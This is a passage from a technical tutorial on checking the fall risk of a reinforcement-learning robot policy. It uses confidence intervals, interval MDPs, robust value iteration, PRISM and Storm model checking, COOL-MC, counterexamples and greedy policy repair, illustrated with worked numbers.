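- **A fixed fresh sample** is best if the policy is final and new runs are cheap and safe. Choose the number of visits n for each state-action pair, run the policy until every pair has reached it, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval once from the first n outcomes of each pair. If the right n is unclear, Budde and colleagues suggest spending part of the error probability on a rough first estimate and using that to calculate n for the main sample. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the robot's first estimate of 1.5% to 7.9% would reduce the main sample from 9,701 recovery attempts to about 3,800.
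- **A preset schedule** suits a test that may end early but only needs a few checks, such as one each time the number of visits doubles. It also works for a training log if the program saved the counts at those points and nobody chose the points after looking at the results.
- **A confidence sequence** is the right choice for a training log that has only final counts, and for any test that someone might stop or extend at any moment because of the results.

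## How errors in transitions change the estimated risk of harm

The safety limit applies to the chance of a fall, but the intervals from the last two sections apply to single transitions. An error in a transition probability changes the estimated fall risk more when the robot leaves that state often, and when the risk differs more between the possible next states.

For a fixed policy, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let x(s) be the true risk from state s and x̂(s) the risk in the empirical model. Each satisfies the averaging rule with its own probabilities. If every episode eventually ends, subtracting one set of equations from the other and solving for the difference gives

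x(Start) − x̂(Start) = sum over s of V(s) · [ sum over s' of (Pπ(s,s') − P̂π(s,s')) · x̂(s') ]

where V(s) is the average number of times the real robot leaves s in one episode. For the robot:

| State | Departures per episode | Error in the model | Difference in risk between next states | Effect on the model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.235 | drift 0.010 too high | 4.8 points | +0.06 points |
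| Edge | 0.247 | fall 0.012 too low | 99 points | −0.29 points |

The effects add up to −0.23 percentage points, the difference between the estimated risk of 1.00% and the true risk of 1.23%. The two probabilities are wrong by almost the same amount, but the error at the Edge changes the estimated risk about five times as much, even though the robot goes there far less often.

In a real application nobody knows the errors, so a safety check needs a limit on their combined effect.

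### A bound for a fixed deadline

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For an action with two possible next states, it is the error in either probability. If every next-state distribution in the model is within distance d of the true one, the model's probability of harm within H steps is off by at most H·d.

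To see why, imagine a real robot and a simulated one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. Two distributions at distance d have at least 1 − d of their probability in common, so we can draw the two next states together in such a way that they match with probability at least 1 − d. After H steps, the robots have taken identical paths with probability at least (1 − d)^H. One can come to harm without the other only if their paths have separated, so the two harm probabilities differ by at most

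1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ H·d

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simpler right-hand side, capped at 1.

The left-hand side is the best possible bound that depends only on d and H. If a state is perfectly safe and the model gives it a chance d of harm at every step, the model's error is exactly 1 − (1 − d)^H. Lobel and Parr use a similar example for discounted rewards. The older proofs in that setting count the same probability as going wrong again at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and d = 0.01, the total reward is at most 100. The original lemma allows an error of 99, and the improved one allows 49.75. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware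 Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress requires changing what the model is trained to get right, because tighter analysis cannot provide it.

The bound is expensive to use. For a deadline of 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, d has to be 0.0001. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single state-action pair with two next states then needs

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.0001²) ≈ 184 million visits

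at 95% confidence. Doubling the deadline quadruples this number, and using 1 − (1 − d)^H instead of H·d saves only about 1%. Clopper-Pearson would need about 18 million visits if the true probability were 5%.

Running the policy 18,445 times and counting the failures gives the same accuracy with at most 1.8 million steps. The bound requires far more steps because it assumes that the robot meets the largest error at every step, always in the same direction, and that a single wrong step decides the outcome. For a deadline of two steps, the actual error of the robot's model is 0.2 percentage points, while the bound allows 2.4.

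Estimating an empirical model is an efficient way to use the data. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the best possible accuracy for a given amount of data, even when there is too little to estimate the model accurately. Standard versions of Q-learning sometimes fall short of that accuracy.

### Why no such bound exists without a deadline

The robot's safety limit covers an unlimited number of steps, and H·d grows without bound as H increases. A better proof would not fix this, as a simple example shows. Suppose the robot stays in one state forever, except for a possible leak to harm at each step. The next table compares leak probabilities of zero and one in a billion.

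| Deadline | Risk with no leak | Risk with a one-in-a-billion leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0 | 0.00001% |
| 1 million steps | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion steps | 0 | 63% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The two next-state distributions differ by only one part in a billion, but the eventual risks differ by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. In the exact formula, this difference is the billion steps the leaky robot spends in the state on average, multiplied by the error of one in a billion. Any leak above zero, however small, changes the eventual risk by the same amount. As with the patrolling robot's safe laps, we cannot determine from any finite log whether the leak exists.

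If no one can rule out a tiny chance of moving from a safe state to a harmful one, it may be more sensible to limit the risk of harm over a fixed number of steps. If that chance is one in a billion per step, it adds a risk of about 1% over a system's lifetime of ten million steps.

### What restores a guarantee

One solution is to know the support, which is the set of next states that are possible after each action. In the example, the eventual risk is 1 if the leak is possible, whatever its size, and 0 if it is impossible. Once the support is fixed, small changes in the probabilities can no longer make the risk jump.

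The errors that matter are then relative ones. Suppose the model has the right support and every estimated probability is between 1 − η and 1 + η times the true one. Let m be the number of states from which both harm and safety are still possible. The estimated risk then differs from the true risk by a factor of at most

((1 + η) / (1 − η))^m

This holds because the solution of the risk equations is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of products, and each product contains one transition probability for each of the m states. For the robot, the numerator is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81. If the transition probabilities have relative errors of up to 10%, the robot's estimated risk is off by a factor of at most 1.49.

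Even if we know which transitions are possible, we don't know how much data is enough. If a state has a one in a billion chance of leading to safety, the same chance of leading to harm, and otherwise leads back to itself, the eventual risk of harm is 50%. If the chance of harm is two in a billion instead, the risk is 67%. Distinguishing these cases takes billions of visits to that state.

A lower limit p_min on all non-zero probabilities solves this problem. An absolute error of d is then a relative error of at most d/p_min, so we can calculate in advance how many visits are enough. The limit also lets us establish the support from the data, as described earlier. Kueffner and colleagues suggest reserving part of the permitted error probability for establishing the support. If the number of states is unknown, half of that part could go to the first 1,000 states, a quarter to the next 1,000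 and so on.

Which assumption is easier to justify depends on the system. If the simulator is written in the modelling language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, one can find p_min from the code without listing all the states. For an unknown error rate, it may be impossible to name a lower limit even when one knows which errors can happen. Kueffner and colleagues take this point from Bazille, Genest and colleagues, whose 2020 paper *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* is about error bounds for a learned chain as a whole. (A PAC, or "probably approximately correct", guarantee means that the answer is within a stated error with at least a stated probability.) The paper also introduced a statistical formula called the "Chen bound", but Meggendorfer and colleagues could not work out how it follows from earlier results or whether it is correct, so Clopper-Pearson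 is the safer choice.

The formula with m in the exponent is mainly of theoretical interest, because with 1,000 undecided states, keeping the factor below 1.1 would require relative errors below about 0.005%. Practical methods instead calculate the worst case for the particular model.

### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) requires the lower limits for each state and action to add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that at least one valid distribution fits between them. An imaginary opponent, usually called "nature", chooses the actual probabilities within these limits.

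If all the confidence intervals are right, the true environment is one of the transition models they allow, so the highest risk under any of those models is at least as high as the true risk. If there is a 95% probability that all the intervals are right, this highest risk is an upper limit on the true risk at 95% confidence.

Robust value iteration finds this highest risk. Like ordinary value iteration, it starts with a risk of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, but it recalculates the worst probabilities in every round. For each state and the policy's action there:

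1. Sort the next states by their current risk, highest first.
2. Give each next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability from the top of the list, filling each next state to its upper limit until the total is 1.
4. Average the current risks using these probabilities. The result is the state's new risk.

Here is one such calculation for an invented action with three next states:

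| Next state | Current risk | Interval | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 100% | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edge | 6% | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Dock | 0% | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After step 2, a probability of 0.19 is left over, of which 0.04 goes to Fall and 0.15 to the Edge. The new risk is 0.05 × 100% + 0.35 × 6% = 7.1%. Starting from the bottom of the list instead would give the lowest possible risk, 2.4%.

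The worst distribution is always at a corner of the allowed region, and sorting finds it without checking every corner. Checking them all would quickly become impractical as the number of next states grows. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, an action with 21 next states has about 3.9 million corners.

For a randomised policy, the program does this for each action and averages the results, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. If the analyst hasn't chosen a policy, the program takes the highest result over all actions, which gives a limit that holds for every policy.

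A worst-case analysis that chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action can overstate the risk of harm. For example, it can treat one edge as more slippery than another even when both have the same surface. The analyst can avoid this by using a method that accounts for the shared surface.

### The robot's worst-case risk

Both of the robot's actions have only two next states, so nature simply chooses the upper limits for drifting and falling. With the Hoeffding intervals, these are 0.257 and 0.140, and the worst-case risk is

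0.257 × 0.140 / (1 − 0.257 × 0.860) = 4.6%

The next table also shows what would happen with ten times as much data and the same frequencies.

| Method | Original log | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.62% | 2.001% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.45% | 1.35% |
| Point estimate | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The true risk is 1.23%, but neither method can establish from the original log that it is within the 2% limit. With ten times the data, the Clopper-Pearson figure is well below the limit, while the Hoeffding figure is still slightly above it. Using the whole error probability for the upper ends would lower the original Clopper-Pearson figure to 2.2%, which is still too high.

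Most of the uncertainty comes from the Edge. If we knew the chance of drifting to be exactly 0.21, the Hoeffding result would drop from 4.6% to 3.6%. If we instead knew the chance of falling to be exactly 8/210, it would drop to 1.3%. Extra recovery attempts would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than extra drives.

Part of the gap between 1.00% and 2.2% arises because we treat the transitions separately, so the worst case makes both of them as bad as possible at once. If all 798 episodes used the final policy and their number was fixed in advance, we could also apply Clopper-Pearson directly to the 8 falls in 798 episodes. The upper limit would then be 1.8%, which passes. We can't do this when the counts come from other policies.

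All these figures also assume that we know every possible next state. If we don't, any probability not covered by the lower limits could belong to an unknown harmful state. After "forward", the Hoeffding lower limits for Dock and Edge leave a probability of 0.094 unaccounted for. If we assume that all of it leads to a fall, and do the same for "recover", the worst-case risk rises from 4.6% to 13.6%.

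### When to stop the iteration

Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes the policy look safer than it is. With the Hoeffding intervals, the robot's worst-case risk is 3.60% after two rounds, 4.40% after four and 4.57% after six, before converging to 4.62%.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that until about a decade ago, popular model checkers had no reliable rule for when to stop and could stop far from the true value. Two groups independently solved this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and approaches the answer from above. For the robot, the lower and upper sequences are at 4.57% and 5.65% after six rounds, and at 4.62% and 4.67% after ten. A safety check should use the higher number.

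Without the zero rule from the first section, the upper sequence would stay at 1 in the Dock forever. The same problem affects any "end component", a set of states that the agent can choose never to leave. Brázdil and colleagues showed that end components are the only obstacle to convergence. The program has to find them and lower their values, to 0 if there is no way out. This requires a correct list of possible transitions, so it also depends on the support.

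### The first practical method for unknown environments

Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method was the first practical one to give PAC guarantees for eventual risks in an unknown MDP. Brázdil and colleagues developed the very slow Q-learning variant mentioned in the first section, mainly to prove that such a guarantee was possible.

Ashok and colleagues compare their method with the earlier one on a state that leads to a goal or a dead end with equal probability. The earlier method would need more than a billion steps before its first update, while theirs can use five samples. If one sample reaches the goal and four reach the dead end, the Hoeffding lower limit on the probability of the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 at an error probability of 10%, so the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the range for this probability is about 0.1 wide.

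The full algorithm alternates between two phases. First it simulates 10,000 episodes and counts the transitions, choosing actions that look promising under the current bounds. Then it recalculates the upper and lower bounds for all states found so far. Given only p_min, it treats any unaccounted probability as reaching the goal for the upper bound and as missing it for the lower bound. Given the number of next states for each action as well, it can assign this probability, once all of them have appeared, to the best one for the upper bound and the worst one for the lower bound.

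The tests covered 16 combinations of models and questions, and the largest model had 83,153 states. Each run was limited to 30 minutes on a single processor core. The next table gives the width of the final range for four of the models.

| Model | States | Number of next states known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Assigning network addresses | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
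| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| FireWire protocol | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 (no progress) |

When the number of next states was known, 14 of the 16 ranges were narrower than 0.1 within six minutes, and eight of those were exact. When only p_min was known, six were narrower than 0.1 after half an hour, and five had not narrowed.

Because of the error in the original code, these results are better evidence of the method's speed than of its exact confidence levels.

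Later work needed fewer samples because it used better intervals and confidence sequences. The program by Kueffner and colleagues also updates the bounds while it samples, rather than in a separate phase. It applies the robust calculation only where needed and uses the new bounds to decide where to sample next. Kueffner and colleagues note that bounds calculated from a fixed log are still correct with the stated confidence but may be far apart.

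### Requirements that go beyond avoiding a state

Some requirements are more complicated than a limit on falls. For example, a patrolling robot might have to return to its charger again and again without ever blocking a doorway. The standard approach translates such a requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the robot's run step by step and tracks whether the requirement is being met. The model checker combines the automaton with the MDP and calculates the probability that the automaton accepts the run.

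Many compact automata are nondeterministic, meaning they sometimes have several possible next steps and accept a run if at least one sequence of choices works. For ordinary MDPs, "good-for-MDPs" automata can make these choices along the way without changing the calculated probability. Bahmani and colleagues found that their correctness for interval MDPs depends on whether the intervals allow a transition's probability to be zero.

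- In a **stable** interval MDP, every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. Nature can change the probabilities but not the support, and the standard good-for-MDPs automata work.
- In an **unstable** interval MDP, at least one transition has a lower limit of zero and an upper limit above zero. Nature can then switch it on or off during the run, like an opponent in a game. This requires "good-for-games" automata, which can make their choices correctly even against an opponent.

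The common shortcut of calculating the chance of reaching a region where success is certain also fails in the unstable case. In a small example from the paper, the best policy meets the requirement with probability 2/3 but reaches such a region with probability only 1/3.

Whether an interval MDP from model-based reinforcement learning is stable depends on how its intervals are computed. Bahmani and colleagues say that such MDPs are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model, which is true of the point estimates but not of the lower end of every interval. The robot's Hoeffding interval for falling starts at 0, so its interval MDP is unstable even though the log contains 8 falls. A Clopper-Pearson interval starts above 0 for any transition that occurred at least once. For a possible transition that never occurred, the analyst can use p_min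 as the lower limit.

Whether a transition's probability is zero or positive can matter even for a limit on falls, which doesn't need a complicated automaton. For the robot that patrols forever, a log of safe laps gives an interval for the probability of a fall on each lap that runs from 0 to some small number. The eventual risk then ranges from 0 to 1, and more safe laps don't narrow that range. If the interval's lower limit is p_min instead of 0, the eventual risk is exactly 1.

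The paper gives two algorithms for stable interval MDPs. One is based on value iteration, and the other repeatedly improves nature's choices and gives exact results. Both handled drone and spacecraft models with up to 14.9 million transitions. The second algorithm took fewer but slower rounds, so the running times were similar overall.

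## Running the safety check and reading its verdict

Probabilistic model checkers can do the risk calculation for models that are far too large to solve by hand. Two of the most widely used, PRISM and Storm, are free and open source. Each needs a model and a property, which for the robot is the 2% limit on falls. Getting from the count table to an answer takes five steps:

1. Start from the states in N0, follow every action the policy can choose and every next state it can lead to, and drop all other states.
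2. Convert the counts for the remaining state-action pairs into probabilities or intervals.
3. Label the unsafe states.
4. Write the safety limit as a property.
5. Run the model checker and compare the result with the limit.

### The model file

In PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads, the robot's model is:

```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 Start, 1 Edge, 2 Dock, 3 Fall
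  [] s=0  -> 790/1000:(s'=2) + 210/1000:(s'=1);
  [] s=1  -> 202/210:(s'=0) + 8/210:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule

label "unsafe" = s=3;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain, the right type of model for a fixed policy. Each line with an arrow gives a condition on the current state, followed by the possible next states and their probabilities. The last of these lines keeps the robot in Dock or Fall once it gets there.

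The model satisfies the property `P<=0.02 [ F "unsafe" ]`, and the query `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` returns 0.010025. This equals 8/798, the failure rate in the log. The two must match if the log contains only complete episodes of one deterministic policy, so comparing them is a good test of the export.

For thousands of states, it is easier to have a script write the transitions as a plain table. In Storm's format for Markov chains, each line contains a state, a next state and a probability. An MDP needs an extra column for the action. PRISM's tables are similar but need small changes by hand before Storm can read them. Both programs now also support a binary format called UMB, which Storm (2026) added in version 1.13.0.

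Two export mistakes can hide a risk. The first is failing to specify where episodes begin, which a plain transition table does not record. According to PRISM's *Explicit Model Import*, this information belongs in the file of labels, and without it PRISM normally starts from state 0. If the script numbered the Dock as 0, the computed risk would be zero. The second is rounding, which turns a fall probability of 0.00003 into zero if the script writes only four decimal places.

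The solver's precision also affects the verdict. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), analyses a children's board game with 22,469 states, in which the players' best chance of winning is 0.631. With the precision loosened from the default of one millionth to 0.1, Storm returns 0.582. That error of about 0.05 is more than twice a 2% limit, so a check against such a limit would be unreliable.

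### Adding a neural policy with COOL-MC

The robot's policy consists of two choices, but a neural network may have to choose an action in thousands of states. In 2022, Gross and three co-authors presented COOL-MC, a tool for checking such policies. It takes an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL property. Starting from the initial state, it runs the network to find the chosen action, adds the possible next states to a Markov chain, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm then checks the chain against the property.

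COOL-MC works with a network of any size because it only uses the network's outputs. The policy must be memoryless, and the states and actions must be discrete.

The original version of COOL-MC kept only a randomised policy's most probable action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* includes every action with a positive probability. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the first method gave a collision probability of 0 and the second gave 1. The second method's model had 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes to build and check, nearly all of it for building.

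COOL-MC can also label the states. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the environment was small enough to check directly with PRISM or Storm, but its states were identified only by numbers. COOL-MC translated each number into the patient measurements it represented and applied the user's labelling rules, so nobody had to label hundreds of states by hand.

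COOL-MC takes the transition probabilities as given and does not estimate them. In the platelet study by Gross, for example, they came from earlier research. If the probabilities are estimated from counts, the computed risk is exact for the empirical model but has no margin of error. To get one, we can use the network only to find the action in each reachable state, and then write a model file with an interval for each transition probability.

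### Three possible verdicts

PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains how to write such a file: an interval simply replaces each probability. With the Clopper-Pearson intervals at 95% overall confidence, rounded outwards, the robot's two main lines become:

```
  [] s=0 -> [0.7595,0.8183]:(s'=2) + [0.1817,0.2405]:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> [0.9206,0.9855]:(s'=0) + [0.0145,0.0794]:(s'=3);
```

For a Markov chain with intervals, PRISM has separate queries for the lowest and highest possible risk. `Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]` gives 0.32% for the robot, and `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` gives 2.45%. The verdict depends on where this range lies relative to the limit:

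| Position of the range | Verdict | Limit that would give the robot this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end at or below the limit | Bound met | 3% |
| Lower end above the limit | Bound broken | 0.2% |
| Anything else | Too little data | 2% |

The robot's point estimate of 1.00% passes the 2% check, but the interval check says that there is too little data.

If all the intervals are right with 95% probability, the chance of wrongly reporting "met" or "broken" is at most 5%. This 5% limit covers only sampling error. Marzari and colleagues point out that to interpret a guarantee, we need to know which aspects of the real system the model preserves. For example, if the robot's state doesn't include whether its wheels are wet, a verdict of "met" applies only to a model that ignores wet wheels.

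It is best to compute both ends of the range. A yes-or-no check of the worst case returns "false" both when the policy is too dangerous and when the log is too short, and these problems need different responses.

Storm's settings for interval MDPs are easy to misread. Volk and colleagues describe a "cooperative" setting, in which the unknown probabilities take the values most favourable to the policy's objective, and a "robust" one, in which they take the least favourable values. The objective is whatever the query maximises or minimises, so if the query maximises the probability of a fall, the robust setting uses the probabilities that make a fall least likely. For the robot, it would return 0.32% instead of 2.45%. Running both settings and using the higher number for the safety check avoids this mistake.

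The range can be wide even if the intervals are narrow. In the board game, letting each face of the die have a probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, turns a 63% chance of winning into a range from 43% to 80%.

### Where more data would help most

After a verdict of "too little data", we need to know which state-action pairs to sample. For a deterministic policy, the gap between the worst-case risk and the point estimate splits exactly into one contribution per pair:

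contribution = (departures from s per episode in the worst case) × (increase in the average risk of the next state)

The second factor compares the average under the worst-case probabilities with the average under the estimated ones, using the point-estimate risks x̂ in both.

| Pair | Departures per episode | Increase in average risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 1.28 | 0.15 points | 0.19 points |
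| Edge, recover | 0.31 | 4.08 points | 1.26 points |

The contributions add up to 1.45 percentage points, the difference between 2.45% and 1.00%. A program can calculate them for every pair without solving the model again for each one.

An extra visit also helps more when a pair has few visits already. An interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so one more visit removes about 1/(2n) of a pair's contribution. For the robot, an extra recovery attempt narrows the result about 30 times as much as an extra drive. Even if we knew the chance of drifting was exactly 0.21, the worst-case risk would still be 2.06%, so extra drives alone would be enough only if they also lowered the estimate.

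If the observed fall rate stayed at 3.8%, about 220 more recovery attempts would bring the worst case below 2%. But the observed rate is, by chance, lower than the true rate of 5%, at which the robot would need about 1,400 attempts in total instead of 430. These figures assume a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Anyone who adds data because the first check was inconclusive needs a confidence sequence or a preset schedule, which requires somewhat more data.

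An analyst can sometimes narrow the range without new data, either by pooling transitions that share a parameter, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, or by establishing which end of each interval matters. Storm can treat an unknown probability as a parameter and analyse whether the risk always rises with it. If it does, the analyst can assign the whole error probability to the upper end, provided they make that choice before looking at the counts.

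### Testing the finished policy directly

If the robot's 798 episodes had been a fixed-size test of the finished policy, applying Clopper-Pearson directly to the 8 falls would give a two-sided 95% interval from 0.43% to 1.97%, so the policy would pass. Budde and colleagues recommend comparing the interval with the limit in this way for direct tests.

Unlike the model-based check, the direct test passes, because it estimates one probability instead of combining two worst cases. It passes only narrowly, since a ninth fall would have raised the upper end to 2.13%.

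A robot with a true risk of 1.23% would fall 8 times or fewer in only about 35% of such tests. With 3,000 episodes, it would pass about 89% of the time. This calculation is worth doing before the test, because repeating a test until the policy passes invalidates the result. Running both kinds of check and reporting the one that passes also invalidates it, unless the checks split the permitted error between them.

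There are other ways to analyse the same episodes:

- **A Bayesian test.** In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) state the required safety and the required confidence as two separate numbers. They start by treating all values of the risk as equally plausible. After 8 falls and 790 safe episodes, the probability that the robot's risk is at most 2% is then 97.9%. This figure depends on the starting assumption, while the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for every possible true risk.
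- **A sequential test.** If only a pass or fail is needed, the sequential probability ratio test allows the tester to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester first has to choose a band around the limit, such as 1.5% to 2.5%, in which either answer is acceptable. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound on that condition.

Direct testing is usually the better choice if the policy is final, new episodes are easy to run and harmless, and there is only one question to answer. It needs almost no memory and does not depend on the Markov property, so it also works for a policy with memory or an environment whose state omits relevant information. Each episode must reach a clear end, so a robot that patrols forever can only be tested up to a deadline.

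The model is better than a count of falls if the data come from several policies, if falls do a lot of damage, or if the policy may change again. It can also show where the risk comes from, which the count cannot.

*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compares model learning with direct sampling on standard benchmarks and randomly generated Markov chains. When both methods had the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, direct sampling was significantly more accurate. The learned models worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off for larger ones. In a leader election protocol, the true probability of success jumps as the number of rounds increases. Direct sampling reproduced these jumps, while the learned model produced a smooth curve.

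Neither approach worked for very rare events. In one communication protocol, the event never appeared in the data, so the learned model gave it a probability of zero.

Wang and colleagues found learning more useful for systems they could not restart many times. One was a water purification testbed, from which they had a single long recording. They learned models of three sensors and tested them on data from another day. The models assigned the next reading an average probability of about 0.97 or more, but the readings changed slowly, which made them easier to predict.

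These results probably understate the value of transition counts. The learning algorithms had to infer the states from sequences of observations, while a Q-learning log already contains them. The experiments also studied one fixed system at a time, so reusing old data for a new policy could not give the learned models an advantage. But for a finished policy that takes few resources to run, the study is good evidence for testing it directly.

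### Finding the cause of a broken bound

If the policy violates the bound, the next step is to find out how it reaches an unsafe state. A counterexample is a set of paths that lead to an unsafe state and whose combined probability exceeds the bound.

Take the policy that always dashes from Start, which has an estimated risk of 3.67%. Two paths are enough to break the 2% limit:

| Path | Probability |
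|---|---|
| Start → Edge → Fall | 1.90% |
| Start → Edge → Start → Edge → Fall | 0.92% |
| Total | 2.82% |

Both paths use "dash", so that is the choice to reconsider.

A counterexample from the point estimates does not prove that the policy breaks the bound. With only 200 dashes and 210 recovery attempts, the interval check on this policy is inconclusive. With ten times as much data and the same frequencies, the risk would be between 2.5% and 5.2%, which would break the bound. The counterexample should then use the most favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. With those, it needs three paths, whose probabilities total 2.27%.

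### Repairing the policy

Repair means changing the policy just enough to meet the limit. It makes sense to check first whether any policy could pass. For an interval MDP, the PRISM query `Pminmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` computes the lowest worst-case risk that any policy can guarantee. If the robot can only choose between "forward" and "dash" at Start, the result is above the 2% limit, so no change to the policy would pass the check with the current log, and only more data could help.

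The 2015 paper on greedy repair by Pathak and colleagues gives a method that also works for large models. It repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the risk from every state, and stop if the risk from the initial state is within the limit.
2. Find the most probable path from the initial state to an unsafe one.
3. Look for a state on that path where the policy can move some probability from a riskier next state to a safer one. Prefer states near the end of the path, because a later change there could undo a repair made earlier on the path.
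4. If there is no such state, try the next most probable path. If no path has one, stop.

A repair lowers the risk from at least one state and never raises it from any other. The method is not allowed to reduce any transition's probability to zero. Pathak and colleagues prove that when no repair is left, the risk is as low as this rule and the allowed probability ranges permit.

Suppose the robot dashes 90% of the time, which gives an estimated risk of 3.28%. Only the choice at Start can be repaired, where "forward" is less likely than dashing to lead to the Edge. Reducing dashes to 47% lowers the estimated risk to 1.98%.

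Pathak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a square grid without entering certain fatal cells. The robot learned its policy through reinforcement learning, and the risk limit was 0.001. They stopped any run that took longer than 45 minutes.

| Grid | Repairs between model checks | Risk before | Risk after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 2 seconds |
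| 256 × 256 | 1 | 0.130 | Below 0.001 | 3 minutes |
| 512 × 512 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | Timed out |
| 512 × 512 | 20 | 0.168 | 0 (rounded) | 3 minutes |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | Timed out |
| 1024 × 1024 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 7 minutes |

The repairs took only a few thousandths of a second, and model checking took most of the time on the larger grids. Checking less often made the 512 × 512 grid manageable, but the repair then went further than necessary. The run on the largest grid finished, but the risk was still 36 times the limit.

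The results do not include how often the repaired robot still reached its target. A robot that never moves is safe, so it is important to check a second property, such as the probability of reaching the dock, after every repair.

**Repair may change only the policy's action probabilities, π(a|s).** A Markov chain combines the policy with the environment, so a program that edits the chain directly can change either. If it lowered the robot's chance of falling during recovery from 3.8% to 1%, the model would pass the safety check, but the real robot would fall as often as before. At Start, repair can set the chance of drifting anywhere from 0.21 to 0.50 by changing how often the robot dashes. At the Edge, the robot has only one action, so repair can't change the transition probabilities there.

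**A repaired policy may depend on actions with little data.** Repair favours actions with a low estimated risk, and an action that the agent rarely tried can look safe by luck. Suppose the robot had also tried "crawl" at the Edge five times and recovered every time. The point estimate of its fall probability would be zero, so a repair would replace "recover" with "crawl", and the estimated risk would be zero. But five safe attempts are compatible with a fall probability of up to 45% at one-sided 95% confidence, and at 45% the risk from Start would be 10.7%.

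To avoid this, the repair can use the worst-case probabilities from the intervals instead of the point estimates. The intervals have to cover every action the repair could have chosen. The repaired policy also needs a new check, because it may visit states the old one avoided. If the repaired policy is safe to run, the best check is to test it directly on new episodes, which had no influence on the repair.

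An analyst can also change the policy by hand. In the platelet study, Gross replaced medium-large orders with smaller ones and ran the model checker again, without retraining the network. The probabilities of a shortage and of a full inventory hardly changed, so these orders were not the main source of either risk.

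## Using the counts for safety while learning continues

So far, the counts have been a by-product that someone reads after training. A program can also read them during training, estimate the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and step in if the risk is too high. Errors in the counts then affect what the agent does. The robot may fall if the program underestimates a risk, or the agent may never try a safe action because the program overestimated its risk.

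The second kind of error tends to last longer. An agent that wrongly treats an action as safe keeps using it, and the resulting falls correct the counts. But once the program blocks an action, the agent logs no new counts for it, so a mistaken block can last for the rest of training.

### A running estimate beside Q-learning

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) records transition counts while running ordinary Q-learning. The user writes a requirement in linear temporal logic, and the method translates it into an automaton. The agent receives a reward when the automaton reaches states that contribute to meeting the requirement. The method uses the counts only in a separate, optional calculation of the highest probability with which any policy could satisfy the requirement.

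This calculation runs in parallel with the learning. It keeps an estimate y(s) for each combination of environment state and automaton state, and updates it as the agent moves around:

y(s) ← max over a of [ sum over s' of P̂(s,a,s') · y(s') ]

The estimates start at 0 where the automaton shows that the requirement can no longer be met, and at 1 everywhere else. The method is a form of value iteration that concentrates on the parts of the environment the agent visits. To avoid dividing by zero, the program starts every N(s,a) at 1 and compensates by counting the first transition twice. If the robot's first recovery attempt had been one of its 8 falls, the estimated fall probability would be 9/211 (4.3%) instead of 8/210 (3.8%).

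Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the calculation on a 40 × 40 grid, where each move had an 85% chance of working as intended, and on a 3 × 3 grid. The results matched the probabilities that PRISM computed from the true model.

The estimate provably converges as visits accumulate without limit, but there is no bound on its error at any earlier point. Early values tend to be too optimistic because most start at 1. Until the robot's first fall, its estimated risk is zero, and there is a 49% chance that 14 recovery attempts pass without a fall. The estimate also describes the best possible policy, which may be much safer than the one the agent is following.

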